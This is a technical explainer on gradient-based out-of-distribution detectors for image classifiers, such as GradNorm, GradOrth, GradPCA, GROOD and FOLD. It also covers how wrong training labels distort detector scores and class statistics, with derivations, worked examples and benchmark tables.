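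Nearest neighbours avoids the assumption but needs more storage. Keeping 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, whereas the class means and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis take about 25 megabytes. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image for nearest neighbours, which is slower than MSP (7.0) but faster than Mahalanobis (35.8). When they kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10 to match, the time fell to 7.0 milliseconds and the storage to about 100 megabytes, while FPR95 changed only from 54.7% to 54.3%.

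## How do gradient-based detectors work?

A gradient-based detector computes a loss on a new image and calculates how that loss would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. Training uses the same kind of derivatives to adjust the network, but the detector uses them only to compute a score.

### What is a parameter gradient?

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mainly the weights in each layer. A loss $L$ measures how far the network's output is from some target. For one parameter $w$, the derivative $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $w$ when everything else stays fixed. If the derivative is 2, raising $w$ by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per parameter, and backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass.

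In training, the target is the image's recorded label. A new image has no label, so the detector needs another target. The choice of target can determine whether a large gradient suggests a familiar or an unfamiliar image.

Some methods use gradients but aren't gradient-based detectors in this sense. ODIN uses them only to shift the image's pixels slightly, as the Mahalanobis method can. The shift makes the network more confident in its prediction, and ODIN then computes a softmax score on the altered image. Huang, Geng and Li point out in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) that this score still comes from the network's output. Other methods penalise gradients during training, which changes the classifier but doesn't provide a way to score a new image.

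### GradNorm

The detector that Huang and colleagues proposed, GradNorm, uses the uniform distribution as its target, so every class should get a probability of $1/K$. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between that target and the softmax output:

$$D(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k(x)}$$

$D$ is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the prediction concentrates on a few of them. GradNorm backpropagates $D$ to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values of the derivatives (the L1 norm of the gradient). A higher total means a more ID-like image.

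When the target is uniform, a confident prediction gives a large gradient because it is far from the target, while an unsure prediction is already close to it and gives a small one. Lee and AlRegib used the same loss in 2020 but argued that unfamiliar images should require bigger changes to the network.

The score has a simple closed form. Inserting the softmax formula into $D$ gives

$$D(x)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)-\log K$$

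and differentiating with respect to one logit leaves

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_k}=p_k(x)-\frac{1}{K}$$

The last layer computes each logit as $f_k=\sum_i W_{ik}\,\phi_i(x)+b_k$. Raising the weight $W_{ik}$ by a small amount therefore raises $f_k$ by $\phi_i$ times that amount and affects no other logit. By the chain rule, the derivative for that weight is $\phi_i\,(p_k-1/K)$. Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives

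$$\mathrm{GradNorm}(x)=\underbrace{\sum_i|\phi_i(x)|}_{\text{feature factor}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|p_k(x)-\frac{1}{K}\right|}_{\text{output factor}}$$

The formula leaves out the biases $b_k$, as GradNorm does. Including them would only add 1 to the feature factor.

Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The output factor is 0.81 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.62, close to its maximum of 1.8. If the top probability is 0.46 and the others are 0.06, the output factor is 0.36 + 9 × 0.04 = 0.72. With a feature factor of 50 in both cases, the scores are 81 and 36. But an image with the confident prediction and a feature factor of 20 scores 32.4, which is lower than the uncertain prediction's score of 36. A low GradNorm score can therefore reflect an uncertain prediction, weak features, or both.

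The formula also helps explain why the uniform target works better than a one-hot target, which treats the predicted class as the label. With the one-hot target, the output factor becomes $2(1-\max_k p_k)$, which is 0.18 for the confident prediction and 1.08 for the unsure one. Familiar images therefore tend to have smaller output factors. If they also have larger features, as they did in this experiment, the two factors shift the score in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues saw heavy overlap between ID and OOD scores with the one-hot target. On SUN, a set of scene photographs, the uniform target lowered FPR95 by 48 percentage points.

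### The original results

The main test used a ResNetv2-101 network trained on ImageNet and averaged over four OOD sets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and textures.

| Detector | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| ODIN | 72.99% | 82.56% |
| MSP | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 62.02% |

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The Mahalanobis baseline predates feature normalisation, and later detectors have overtaken GradNorm on ImageNet.

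The ablations still show which parts of the method matter. The FPR95 of 54.70% above came from using the last layer alone. Using every parameter in the network raised it to 69.35%, and using only the first block of layers raised it to 73.52%. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, raised it to 76.83%. The feature factor alone gave 71.00% and the output factor alone gave 73.18%, both much worse than their product.

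Tripling the width of the same architecture didn't help either; FPR95 rose from about 56% to 66%. On CIFAR-10, with a small ResNet-20, GradNorm had the best average FPR95 (28.4%) and AUROC (93.1%) of the five detectors.

### Do the gradients matter?

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) objected that GradNorm does not need backpropagation if it is just a product of two quantities from the forward pass, and they tested this objection. They argued that GradNorm works because it combines the size of the features with the shape of the predicted distribution, and that the two can be combined with less computation.

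"How Useful Are Gradients for OOD Detection, Really?" compared gradient scores with scores that use no gradients, on all six ID–OOD pairs from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and on the ImageNet test that Huang and colleagues had used. It introduced a gradient score called ExGrad, which averages the gradient norm over possible labels, weighting each label by the probability the network gives it. At the last layer, ExGrad also factorises into twice the feature factor times $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$.

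| Score | Small datasets, AUROC | ImageNet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm's output factor alone | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| ExGrad | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Energy alone | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| GradNorm | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Feature factor × negative energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

Different gradient-free scores performed best on the small datasets and on ImageNet. On the small datasets, GradNorm's output factor alone had an AUROC of 93.5%, and multiplying it by the feature factor lowered this to 90.6%. On ImageNet, the same multiplication raised the AUROC from 81.6% to 86.4%, and replacing the output factor with negative energy raised it further. Igoe and colleagues got 91.7% on ImageNet with a different norm for the features, but they acknowledge that they chose that norm using the test sets.

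They also tested the idea that gradients reveal missing features. If an unfamiliar image required the network to learn new features, the gradients of the earlier layers, which extract features, should show it. Their score, BatchGrad, includes one training image from every class in its loss, so that a parameter change can't fit the new image while ignoring the familiar ones. BatchGrad's average AUROC was 78.7% with the whole network's gradient and 92.5% with the last layer's alone. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the whole-network version performed at chance level.

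(One of their weaker scores is a curiosity. It averages the gradients of $\log p_k$ over the network's own probabilities before taking the norm. That average is the gradient of $\sum_k p_k$, which always equals 1, so the score should be exactly zero for every image. It still had an AUROC of 72.5–74.1%, presumably because rounding errors differ between ID and OOD images.)

GradNorm is normally computed from the last layer's weight gradient, which is the feature vector multiplied by the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The score therefore contains no information beyond the features and the predicted probabilities. The same is true of any other score that uses only last-layer weight gradients.

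The objection is weaker for gradients from earlier layers, which the two-factor formula doesn't cover because they also depend on the weights and activations between those layers and the output. Igoe and colleagues found such gradients unhelpful, but most of their scores reduced a very long vector to its norm, which discards its direction. They acknowledge that gradients may contain useful information that existing methods don't extract.

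The factorisation also helps explain a serious failure of GradNorm on other networks. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, GradNorm's AUROC for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was 54.9% on near-OOD and 57.6% on far-OOD images, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for MSP. When only one class has a probability above $1/K$, the output factor equals $2(\max_k p_k-1/K)$, so it ranks images exactly as MSP does. The output factor therefore can't have caused much of the gap, which leaves the feature factor as the main cause.

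This problem is worse when the network is very confident. With ten classes, top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 give output factors of 1.78 and 1.798, only 1% apart, so even a modest difference in the size of the features determines which image scores higher. If OOD images have larger features, GradNorm ranks them as more familiar. This may explain why its AUROC was between 35% and 48%, worse than guessing, with two transformers trained on ImageNet.

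### Keeping the gradient's direction

Several later methods test whether a new image's gradient points in the directions typical of training data. They usually project the gradient onto a subspace, which means keeping only the part that lies along a chosen set of directions.

*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) finds the main directions of the features from a small sample of training images, keeping enough directions to account for 97% of the features' total squared length. For a new image, it projects the last-layer gradient onto those directions and uses the L2 norm of the result as the score. A higher score means the image more closely resembles in-distribution data.

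This is still a last-layer gradient, so the score factorises too. If $e(x)$ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits and $P$ is the projection, then

$$\mathrm{GradOrth}(x)=\|e(x)\|_2\,\|P\phi(x)\|_2$$

The second factor is the length of the part of the features inside the main subspace, whereas ViM uses the length of the part outside it. So the objection from Igoe and colleagues also applies to GradOrth, even though its score uses more than the size of the features.

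On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, GradOrth had an average FPR95 of about 19%. The next-best method, which removes part of the network's activations, had 23%, and GradNorm had 40%. On CIFAR-10, GradOrth had an FPR95 of 12.3%, compared with 15.1% for the next-best method.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the network's full parameter gradient. They differentiate the energy score, which needs no target label:

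$$\nabla_\theta E(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\,\nabla_\theta f_k(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. During set-up, the detectors rescale each coordinate of the gradient using its mean and variance on the training data. The resulting vector is far too long to compare directly, so they reduce it to a much shorter one.

There are two ways to choose the directions onto which gradients are projected. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which training gradients vary most and needs no labels. Using the average gradient of each class takes less computation but requires labels. In a ten-class test, projecting onto the ten class averages left out a part equal to 68% of a test gradient's length. That figure was 62% with ten PCA directions and 8% with 200.

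The short vector can then replace the ordinary features in an existing detector. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this raised AUROC by 6.0 points to 93.1% for energy and by 2.8 points to 88.1% for nearest neighbours, but lowered it by 14.8 points to 49.3% for Mahalanobis. An ensemble of forward features and gradients did best, with an AUROC of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 19.6%. The MSP and energy versions also require training an additional linear network on the reduced gradients.

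### GradPCA

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) builds on how a training step on one image would affect a classifier's output on another. The inner product of the two images' gradients measures this effect. In a well-trained network, the effect is strong within a class and weak between classes, so the gradients of familiar images lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes.

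Set-up computes the average gradient of each class, subtracts the overall average $\bar g$ and applies PCA to the results. The detector then projects a new image's centred gradient onto this subspace and measures how much of its length remains:

$$s(x)=\frac{\|P(g(x)-\bar g)\|_2}{\|g(x)-\bar g\|_2}$$

If the part of the gradient inside the subspace has length 4 and the part outside has length 3, the total length is 5 and the score is 4/5, or 0.8. An image whose gradient lies entirely inside the subspace scores 1. Unlike GradNorm's score, this score doesn't rise just because the gradient is large, since it divides by the total length.

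By default, GradPCA uses only the parameters of the last hidden layer, one layer before the weights that GradNorm uses. It has to combine the logits into a single output before differentiating. The paper's method section uses the largest logit, but its experiments section uses the average, so anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code.

The theory guarantees that an image with a low enough score is OOD, provided the estimated subspace is close to the true one. The threshold gets stricter as the estimation error grows. An image that scores above the threshold may still be OOD, because its gradient can lie inside the subspace.

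Seleznova and colleagues also retested older methods on two ImageNet networks. One had first trained on a larger general image collection and the other had trained on ImageNet alone. These are average AUROCs over four OOD sets:

| Detector | Pretrained network | ImageNet-only network |
|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 74.7% | 43.6% |
| Low-dimensional gradients | 73.6% | 78.0% |
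| Nearest neighbours | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| GAIA-Z | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| Energy | 67.6% | 83.9% |
| GradOrth | 66.1% | 90.3% |
| GAIA-A | 47.4% | 87.9% |

GradPCA is the only detector in the table that does comparatively well on both networks. GradOrth does slightly better than GradPCA on the second but worse than nearest neighbours on the first, where its FPR95 was 96%, compared with 19% in its original test. A gradient method's published result on one network is evidently a poor predictor of how it will do on another, even when both networks have clean labels and similar accuracy.

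GradPCA also blurs the line between the two families, because it works much as Mahalanobis does but with gradients in place of features.

### GAIA and GROOD

Neither of the next two methods differentiates with respect to the network's parameters.

*GAIA* (2023) differentiates the class outputs with respect to the network's internal feature maps. Researchers normally use these derivatives to explain a prediction by showing which parts of the feature maps contributed to it. GAIA treats an abnormal pattern in them as a sign of an OOD image. The GAIA-Z version looks for an unusual shortage of zeros among the derivatives, while the GAIA-A version uses a channel-by-channel average. Both combine the abnormalities from different layers and channels into a single number and need no stored statistics from the training data.

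In four comparisons in the GAIA paper, the average FPR95 of GAIA-Z ranged from 3.3% to 38.6%. In tests by Seleznova and colleagues on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 88.6% on a network trained from scratch, higher than energy (84.3%) or Mahalanobis (83.7%). On a pretrained network, its AUROC fell to 64.0%, while that of Mahalanobis rose to 90.7%.

GROOD adds an artificial reference point, the OOD prototype $q$, to the feature space. It first averages the features of each class to get class prototypes. It then mixes each training image's early-layer features in equal parts with the prototype of the class the network ranks second for that image, which gives synthetic examples near the boundary between classes. It discards the examples closest to the class prototypes and averages the rest to get $q$.

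For a new image, GROOD uses the negative distances to all the prototypes as logits and applies softmax, which gives a probability $p_{\text{OOD}}$ for the artificial class. It then assumes that the image belongs to one of the known classes and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $q$:

$$g(x)=p_{\text{OOD}}(x)\,\frac{\phi(x)-q}{\|\phi(x)-q\|_2}$$

This vector points from $q$ towards the image's features, and its length is the OOD probability. The final score is the distance from $g(x)$ to the nearest such vector among the training images, so a higher score means the image is more OOD-like. The formula contains only features and distances, so GROOD doesn't need backpropagation for it either. GROOD is nearly a nearest-neighbour detector with transformed features.

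The transformation helps. On CIFAR-10, using only the distance to an OOD prototype gave a near-OOD AUROC of 79.9%. Using only the size of the gradient gave 89.4%, and the full method gave 91.2%, 0.6 points more than ordinary nearest neighbours (90.6%). On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, GROOD had the best near-OOD result in its comparison, 78.9% against 78.2% for the runner-up. ElAraby and colleagues also describe it as the best on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, with 84.4%, but their table lists GAIA at 86.2%.

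### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, examine the gradients that would strengthen a network's prediction. These gradients point in fairly consistent directions around an ID image but conflict around an OOD image. The method suppresses the feature coordinates through which they inflate confidence on OOD images, then estimates the new logits with a first-order approximation instead of running the network again. Because it uses the gradient to change the features before scoring, the method is partway between ODIN and GradNorm.

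*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents FOLD, which uses second derivatives to measure curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. On a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters was 203 for ID images, 1,228 for near-OOD and 3,417 for far-OOD. Computing this for every new image would be slow, so FOLD instead uses the curvature of the negative energy $-E(x)$ with respect to the features.

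That curvature also has a forward-pass formula. If $w_k$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $k$ and $\bar w=\sum_k p_k w_k$ is the average weight vector under the predicted probabilities, the total curvature is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\|w_k-\bar w\|_2^2$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and grows when the prediction is split between classes with very different weight vectors. A simpler version, which Park and colleagues also tested, measures curvature with respect to the logits. This equals $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, the output factor of ExGrad. It is 0.171 for the confident example prediction above and 0.756 for the unsure one. The version with weight vectors had a slightly higher average AUROC, 86.8% against 86.0%.

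Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides the features by $\|\phi(x)\|_2^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Without this step, long feature vectors can push the softmax probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the curvature vanishes. Values of $\alpha$ near 1 worked best on CIFAR and values around 0.2 on ImageNet, where full normalisation severely degraded detection.

Across four ID datasets, FOLD averaged 87.2% AUROC, compared with 86.2% for nearest neighbours. A variant that also clips unusually large activations reached 87.9%. But much of FOLD's advantage depends on the choice of $\alpha$. An automatic version, AutoFOLD, takes validation images, removes the logit of the labelled class and picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the altered images from the originals. It averaged 86.2% AUROC, practically the same as nearest neighbours.

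### Where labels enter

| Detector | What it differentiates | What set-up needs | Recorded labels in set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Divergence from uniform, by last-layer weights | Nothing | None |
| GradOrth | Loss, by last-layer weights | Main directions of a few images' features | Only to draw equally from each class |
| Low-dimensional gradients, PCA | Energy, by all parameters | Mean, variance and main directions of training gradients | None for the directions |
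| Low-dimensional gradients, class averages | Energy, by all parameters | Average gradient per class, mean, variance | Yes |
| GradPCA | Combined logits, by last-hidden-layer parameters | Average gradient per class | Yes |
| GAIA | Class outputs, by feature maps | Nothing | None |
| GROOD | Prototype loss, by the OOD prototype | Class and OOD prototypes, all training gradients | Yes |
| FOLD | Negative energy twice, by features | A value for $\alpha$ | Only in AutoFOLD |

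The entries for low-dimensional gradients cover only the reduction step. The detector applied to the reduced vectors may itself need labels, as Mahalanobis does to compute its class means.

GradPCA and GROOD are more exposed to label noise than GradNorm, because a mislabelled training image goes into the wrong class average even if the network classifies it correctly. Seleznova and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with clusters or model-assigned labels. ElAraby and colleagues warn that GROOD may struggle when the ID data are noisy or the network doesn't separate its classes clearly. The newer methods have not yet been tested with noisy labels.

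Wrong labels can affect the GradNorm score only through the trained network. They can change the size of the features, and they can lower the output factor by flattening the predicted probabilities. Because the score factorises, these two effects can be measured separately.

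## How do wrong training labels reach a detector's score?

Wrong labels can affect a detector's score in two ways. During training, they change the network, and with it the features, logits and gradients of every new image, which affects every post-hoc detector. At set-up, they corrupt the statistics, such as class means, that some detectors compute from labelled images. Nearest neighbours, ViM and GradNorm avoid this second effect because they do not use recorded labels at set-up. An experiment can isolate the set-up effect by keeping the trained network fixed and changing only the labels that the detector uses.

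### Early learning and memorisation

A network trained on noisy labels usually learns the true classes before it learns the errors. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later it memorised the errors, and its predictions for those images came to match the wrong labels.

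The gradient of the training loss explains this order. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k-y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. An untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so all images contribute gradients of about the same size, and the most common label among similar images determines the direction of the update. With 40% uniform noise, 60% of the trucks are labelled "truck" and only 4.4% are labelled "frog", so the network first learns to predict "truck" for them.

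Once the network recognises trucks, the wrong labels supply nearly all of the gradient, even though correct labels still outnumber them by three to two. If the network now gives a picture of a truck a probability of 0.99 for "truck" and 0.001 for "frog", the error is 0.01 when the picture is labelled "truck" and 0.999 when it is labelled "frog". Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier with two classes and high-dimensional data, so it isn't limited to deep networks.

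*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network with two classes. Each image combines a pattern that indicates its class with a random pattern of its own. In the first stage, the network assigns every training image to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, it uses the random patterns to fit a substantial share of the wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the lower of the two classes' flip rates, so at least 10% if both rates are 20%. The test images in this proof reuse random patterns from the training set, to mimic misleading details that recur in real data. The bound may not apply to tests without such details.

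Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite evidence that networks memorise human labelling errors more readily than synthetic class-conditional errors at the same noise rate. Experiments with synthetic noise may therefore underestimate how much networks memorise human errors.

### What memorisation does to the features

With clean labels, long training tends to pull the features of each class into a tight cluster. In the limit, called neural collapse, each class shrinks to a single point and the class means spread out evenly around the overall mean. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, is then $-1/(K-1)$, so with ten classes any two means are about 96° apart. Full collapse takes very long training, but *MahaVar* notes that networks show the same trend well before then.

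Tight clusters should help a detector because they leave more empty space where unfamiliar inputs can stand out. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with tighter clusters gave better OOD detection, with a correlation of 0.77. Their detector used the energy score and they didn't study label noise, so this is only indirect evidence about distance-based detectors with noisy labels.

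Memorising wrong labels makes the clusters of new images wider. Suppose two truck photographs look nearly the same, but one has the label "frog". To fit both labels, the network must map similar images to distant points in feature space, and it then places new trucks less consistently as well. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, call this widening dilation. They measure it on test images with

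$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between class means and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. The value is near zero when the clusters are tight relative to the distances between them.

Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of classes from four image datasets and replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the labels with random ones. They measured memorisation by how far the features of these training images lay from the average features of test images in their true class. While memorisation was modest, $\sqrt{\mathcal{NC}_1}$ on test images rose roughly linearly with it. Their mathematical model assumes this relationship and covers only two classes, though they saw similar trends in experiments with more.

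Wrong labels can do damage that doesn't show up in statistics from the training images. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural collapse occurred even with completely random labels, because a large enough network can move each training image into the cluster for its recorded class. Statistics from those images would suggest tight, well-separated classes, while new ID images would be more spread out. A Mahalanobis detector that used these statistics would have a covariance matrix too small for new images, so it could mistake ordinary ID images for OOD ones.

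Most of the memorisation happens in the later layers. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 after randomising half the labels. By the end of training, the later layers grouped the affected images by their random labels, but the early layers still grouped them by true class. Resetting only the final convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training gave the network more than 90% of the best early-stopped network's accuracy.

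This is a problem for most detectors, because they use only the features just before the last layer. Gram and the Mahalanobis ensemble also use earlier layers, which should protect them from some of the effects of memorisation.

Wrong labels can make nearest-neighbour detection worse through training alone. In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) plotted CIFAR-10 features at increasing rates of uniform label noise and found that the class clusters became distorted and mixed together. In their benchmark, the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour detection rose from 33.8% at 10% noise to 49.7% at 50%.

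### What wrong labels do to class statistics

The following calculation illustrates the set-up route. It is not a published result, and it assumes that the features are fixed and still cluster by true class. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes with true means $\mu_c$ and overall mean $\bar\mu$. Let $W$ be the shared covariance within the true classes and $B$ the covariance of the class means around $\bar\mu$.

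With uniform noise at rate $e$, a fraction $1-e$ of the images labelled $c$ really belong to class $c$, and $e/(K-1)$ come from each of the other classes. The mean that the detector computes is therefore

$$m_c=(1-e)\mu_c+\frac{e}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq c}\mu_j=s\,\mu_c+(1-s)\,\bar\mu,\qquad s=1-\frac{eK}{K-1}$$

Every class mean moves towards the overall mean and keeps only a fraction $s$ of its original distance from it.

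The covariance follows from the fact that changing labels doesn't move any features. The total covariance stays at $W+B$. Because the means have shrunk by the factor $s$, the covariance between them falls to $s^2B$, and the rest becomes covariance within the recorded classes:

$$W_{\text{noisy}}=W+B-s^2B=W+(1-s^2)B$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, $s=5/9$, or about 0.56. The class means move 44% closer to the centre, and the within-class covariance increases by $0.69B$.

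Suppose a truck image's features lie exactly at the true truck mean and an OOD image's features lie at the overall mean. With clean labels, the truck is at distance zero from the recorded truck mean. With 40% noise, the truck is 4/9 of the original centre-to-truck distance from the recorded mean, and the OOD image is 5/9 of that distance away. Both deviations lie along the same line, so the covariance matrix scales them equally, and their squared Mahalanobis distances are in the ratio 16 to 25. The two distances are equal at 45% noise, and above that the OOD image is closer to the recorded truck mean than the truck is.

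This example is close to a worst case, because the OOD image differs from the truck only in a direction that separates the classes. The differences between ten class means span at most nine of the 512 dimensions in a ResNet-18's feature space. In the other 503 directions, wrong labels change neither the means nor the within-class covariance, provided there are enough images. If those directions are uncorrelated with the nine, an OOD image that stands out in them will still stand out when some labels are wrong.

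Relative Mahalanobis depends more on the directions that separate classes, because it subtracts the distance to an overall Gaussian. That Gaussian doesn't change with the labels, but the class Gaussians become more like it as noise increases. With ten classes and 90% noise, $s$ is zero and the class Gaussians are identical to the overall one, so every image gets a score of zero.

Label noise should affect GradPCA less than its use of class averages suggests. By the same calculation, uniform noise shortens the average gradients' deviations from the overall average but leaves their directions unchanged, and GradPCA uses only the subspace that those directions span. Even with class-conditional noise, each average computed from the recorded labels is a mixture of the true class averages, so it stays in the same subspace. Sampling error is still a problem because its effect grows as the averages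 move closer together.

Real noise also affects the class means less evenly. If trucks and automobiles swap 30% of their labels at random, each mean moves 30% of the way towards the other, and the other eight class means don't move. If the errors depend on the image, the mislabelled trucks aren't a random sample of trucks, so the 30% figure no longer holds. Many may already have features between the two clusters, so relabelling them would shift the means less.

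As the network memorises mislabelled training images, it moves them into the clusters for their recorded classes. The means of those classes then move apart, and the extra within-class covariance shrinks. The set-up route can therefore become less harmful late in training, while the test clusters are widening.

### Changing the set-up labels on a fixed network

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, isolated the effect of wrong labels at set-up for classification. They trained networks on partly random labels, then built a simple classifier from the features in each layer. The classifier finds the main directions of each class's training features and assigns a test image to the class whose directions fit best. They built one version with the noisy labels and another with the true labels, both on the same trained network.

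On MNIST, with about 72% of the training labels wrong, the network's own test accuracy was 34%, but the noisy version of the simple classifier exceeded 80% in the later layers. Nearest-class-mean and nearest-neighbour classifiers gave similar results. The calculation above helps explain the high accuracy. Uniform noise shrinks all the class means by the same factor, so the nearest mean is usually still the right one, and classification depends only on which mean is nearest. The shrinkage can still change an OOD score, because that score depends on the distance to the nearest mean.

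True labels sometimes helped much more than noisy ones. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, the simple classifier beat the network's own accuracy by up to 65% in relative terms with noisy labels and by up to 338% with true ones. Even when all the training labels were random, the version with true labels reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, though handwritten digits are easy to classify from raw pixels. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 4%, against 1% for guessing. So a lot of information about the true classes can survive noisy training, but the amount depends on the task. These experiments didn't test OOD detection.

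### What label noise does to GradNorm

The effect of uniform noise on GradNorm's output factor is easy to calculate. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. If a network can't tell which trucks are mislabelled, its best prediction for any truck at 40% noise is 0.6 for "truck" and about 0.044 for each of the other nine classes. The output factor is then

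$$|0.6-0.1|+9\times|0.044-0.1|\approx 1.0$$

compared with 1.8 for a fully confident prediction. In general, the factor falls from $2(1-1/K)$ to $2(1-1/K-e)$, which is a reduction by exactly the same $s$ as for the class means. This result assumes that the network has learned how often labels are wrong without memorising individual errors. A network that has memorised them can be very confident on its training images, and its confidence on new images is harder to predict.

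The feature factor may also change. The top logit must exceed the others by only 2.6 to give one class a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.044, but by 9.1 to give a top probability of 0.999. The network could produce the smaller gap with smaller features, smaller last-layer weights or weaker alignment between the two, but only smaller features would reduce the feature factor.

AUROC depends only on how ID and OOD images rank against each other, so it would not change if noise cut every image's score by 44%. Detection gets worse only if ID and OOD scores overlap more.

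Suppose an OOD image has an output factor of 0.8 and a feature factor of 65, which multiply to a score of 52. An ID image with a feature factor of 50 has an output factor of 1.8 if the network is fully confident, so it scores 90. If label noise lowers the ID image's output factor to 1.0 and leaves the OOD image unchanged, the ID score falls to 50, below the OOD score. If noise lowers both output factors by the same proportion, the ID image still scores higher.

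Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' score distributions fit this account. On Clothing1M, uniform noise lowered confidence across ID images. Class-conditional and real noise left the network more confident on some images than on others, because it could learn which classes or kinds of image had unreliable labels. In the supplement's CIFAR-10 histograms, ID and OOD scores overlap more as noise increases for nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis, MSP and the largest logit.

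### Many noisy labels or a few clean ones?

Someone with a noisy training set and a small set of carefully checked labels could use either to set up a detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared the two on the same trained networks. For the CIFAR datasets, they compared using 50,000 training images with possibly wrong labels to using 1,000 validation images with clean labels. For Clothing1M, they had 24,637 training images and 7,465 validation images.

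Their statistical test produces a number between 0 and 1 for the claim that one option is better than the other. A value below 0.5 supports the claim, and values closer to 0 support it more strongly.

| Detector | Better set-up data | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Noisy training set | 0.19 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Noisy training set | 0 |
| OpenMax | Noisy training set | 0 |
| Gram | Clean validation set | 0.23 |
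| SHE | No significant difference | 0.63 for training, 1 for validation |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data often matters more than the quality of its labels, even when over 30% of the labels are wrong. They suggest that more data makes class statistics more accurate. For Mahalanobis, more data probably helps mainly by improving the estimate of the covariance matrix. With 512 features, this matrix has 131,328 separate entries, far too many to estimate well from 1,000 images.

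Estimating the covariance from a small clean set removes the distortion caused by uniform label noise but adds sampling error in all 512 directions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that estimates from 1,000 images would range from about 0.08 to 2.9, while estimates from 50,000 would range from about 0.81 to 1.21. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so the small set would give some directions about 12 times their proper weight. Uniform label noise, by contrast, distorts the covariance in at most nine directions when there are ten classes.

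The small sample also makes the class means less reliable. With CIFAR-100, the clean set has about ten images per class, compared with 500 in the training set. OpenMax has a further problem because it models the extreme distances within each class. The benchmark's configuration uses the 20 largest, which is more than the clean set provides per class.

SHE has no covariance matrix to estimate, so a small set should hurt it less. It also uses only images whose predicted class matches their label, which excludes many of the mislabelled ones as long as the network hasn't memorised them. This may be why clean labels gave SHE no clear advantage.

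Gram's slightly better performance with clean validation images is harder to interpret. If the detector grouped images by recorded label, as the main paper implies, mislabelled images could widen its class ranges, and adding more images could never narrow them. But the supplement describes grouping images by predicted class and using recorded labels only for classes that the network never predicts. In that case, wrong labels would have little direct effect on the ranges, and the advantage might come from using images that the network hadn't trained on.

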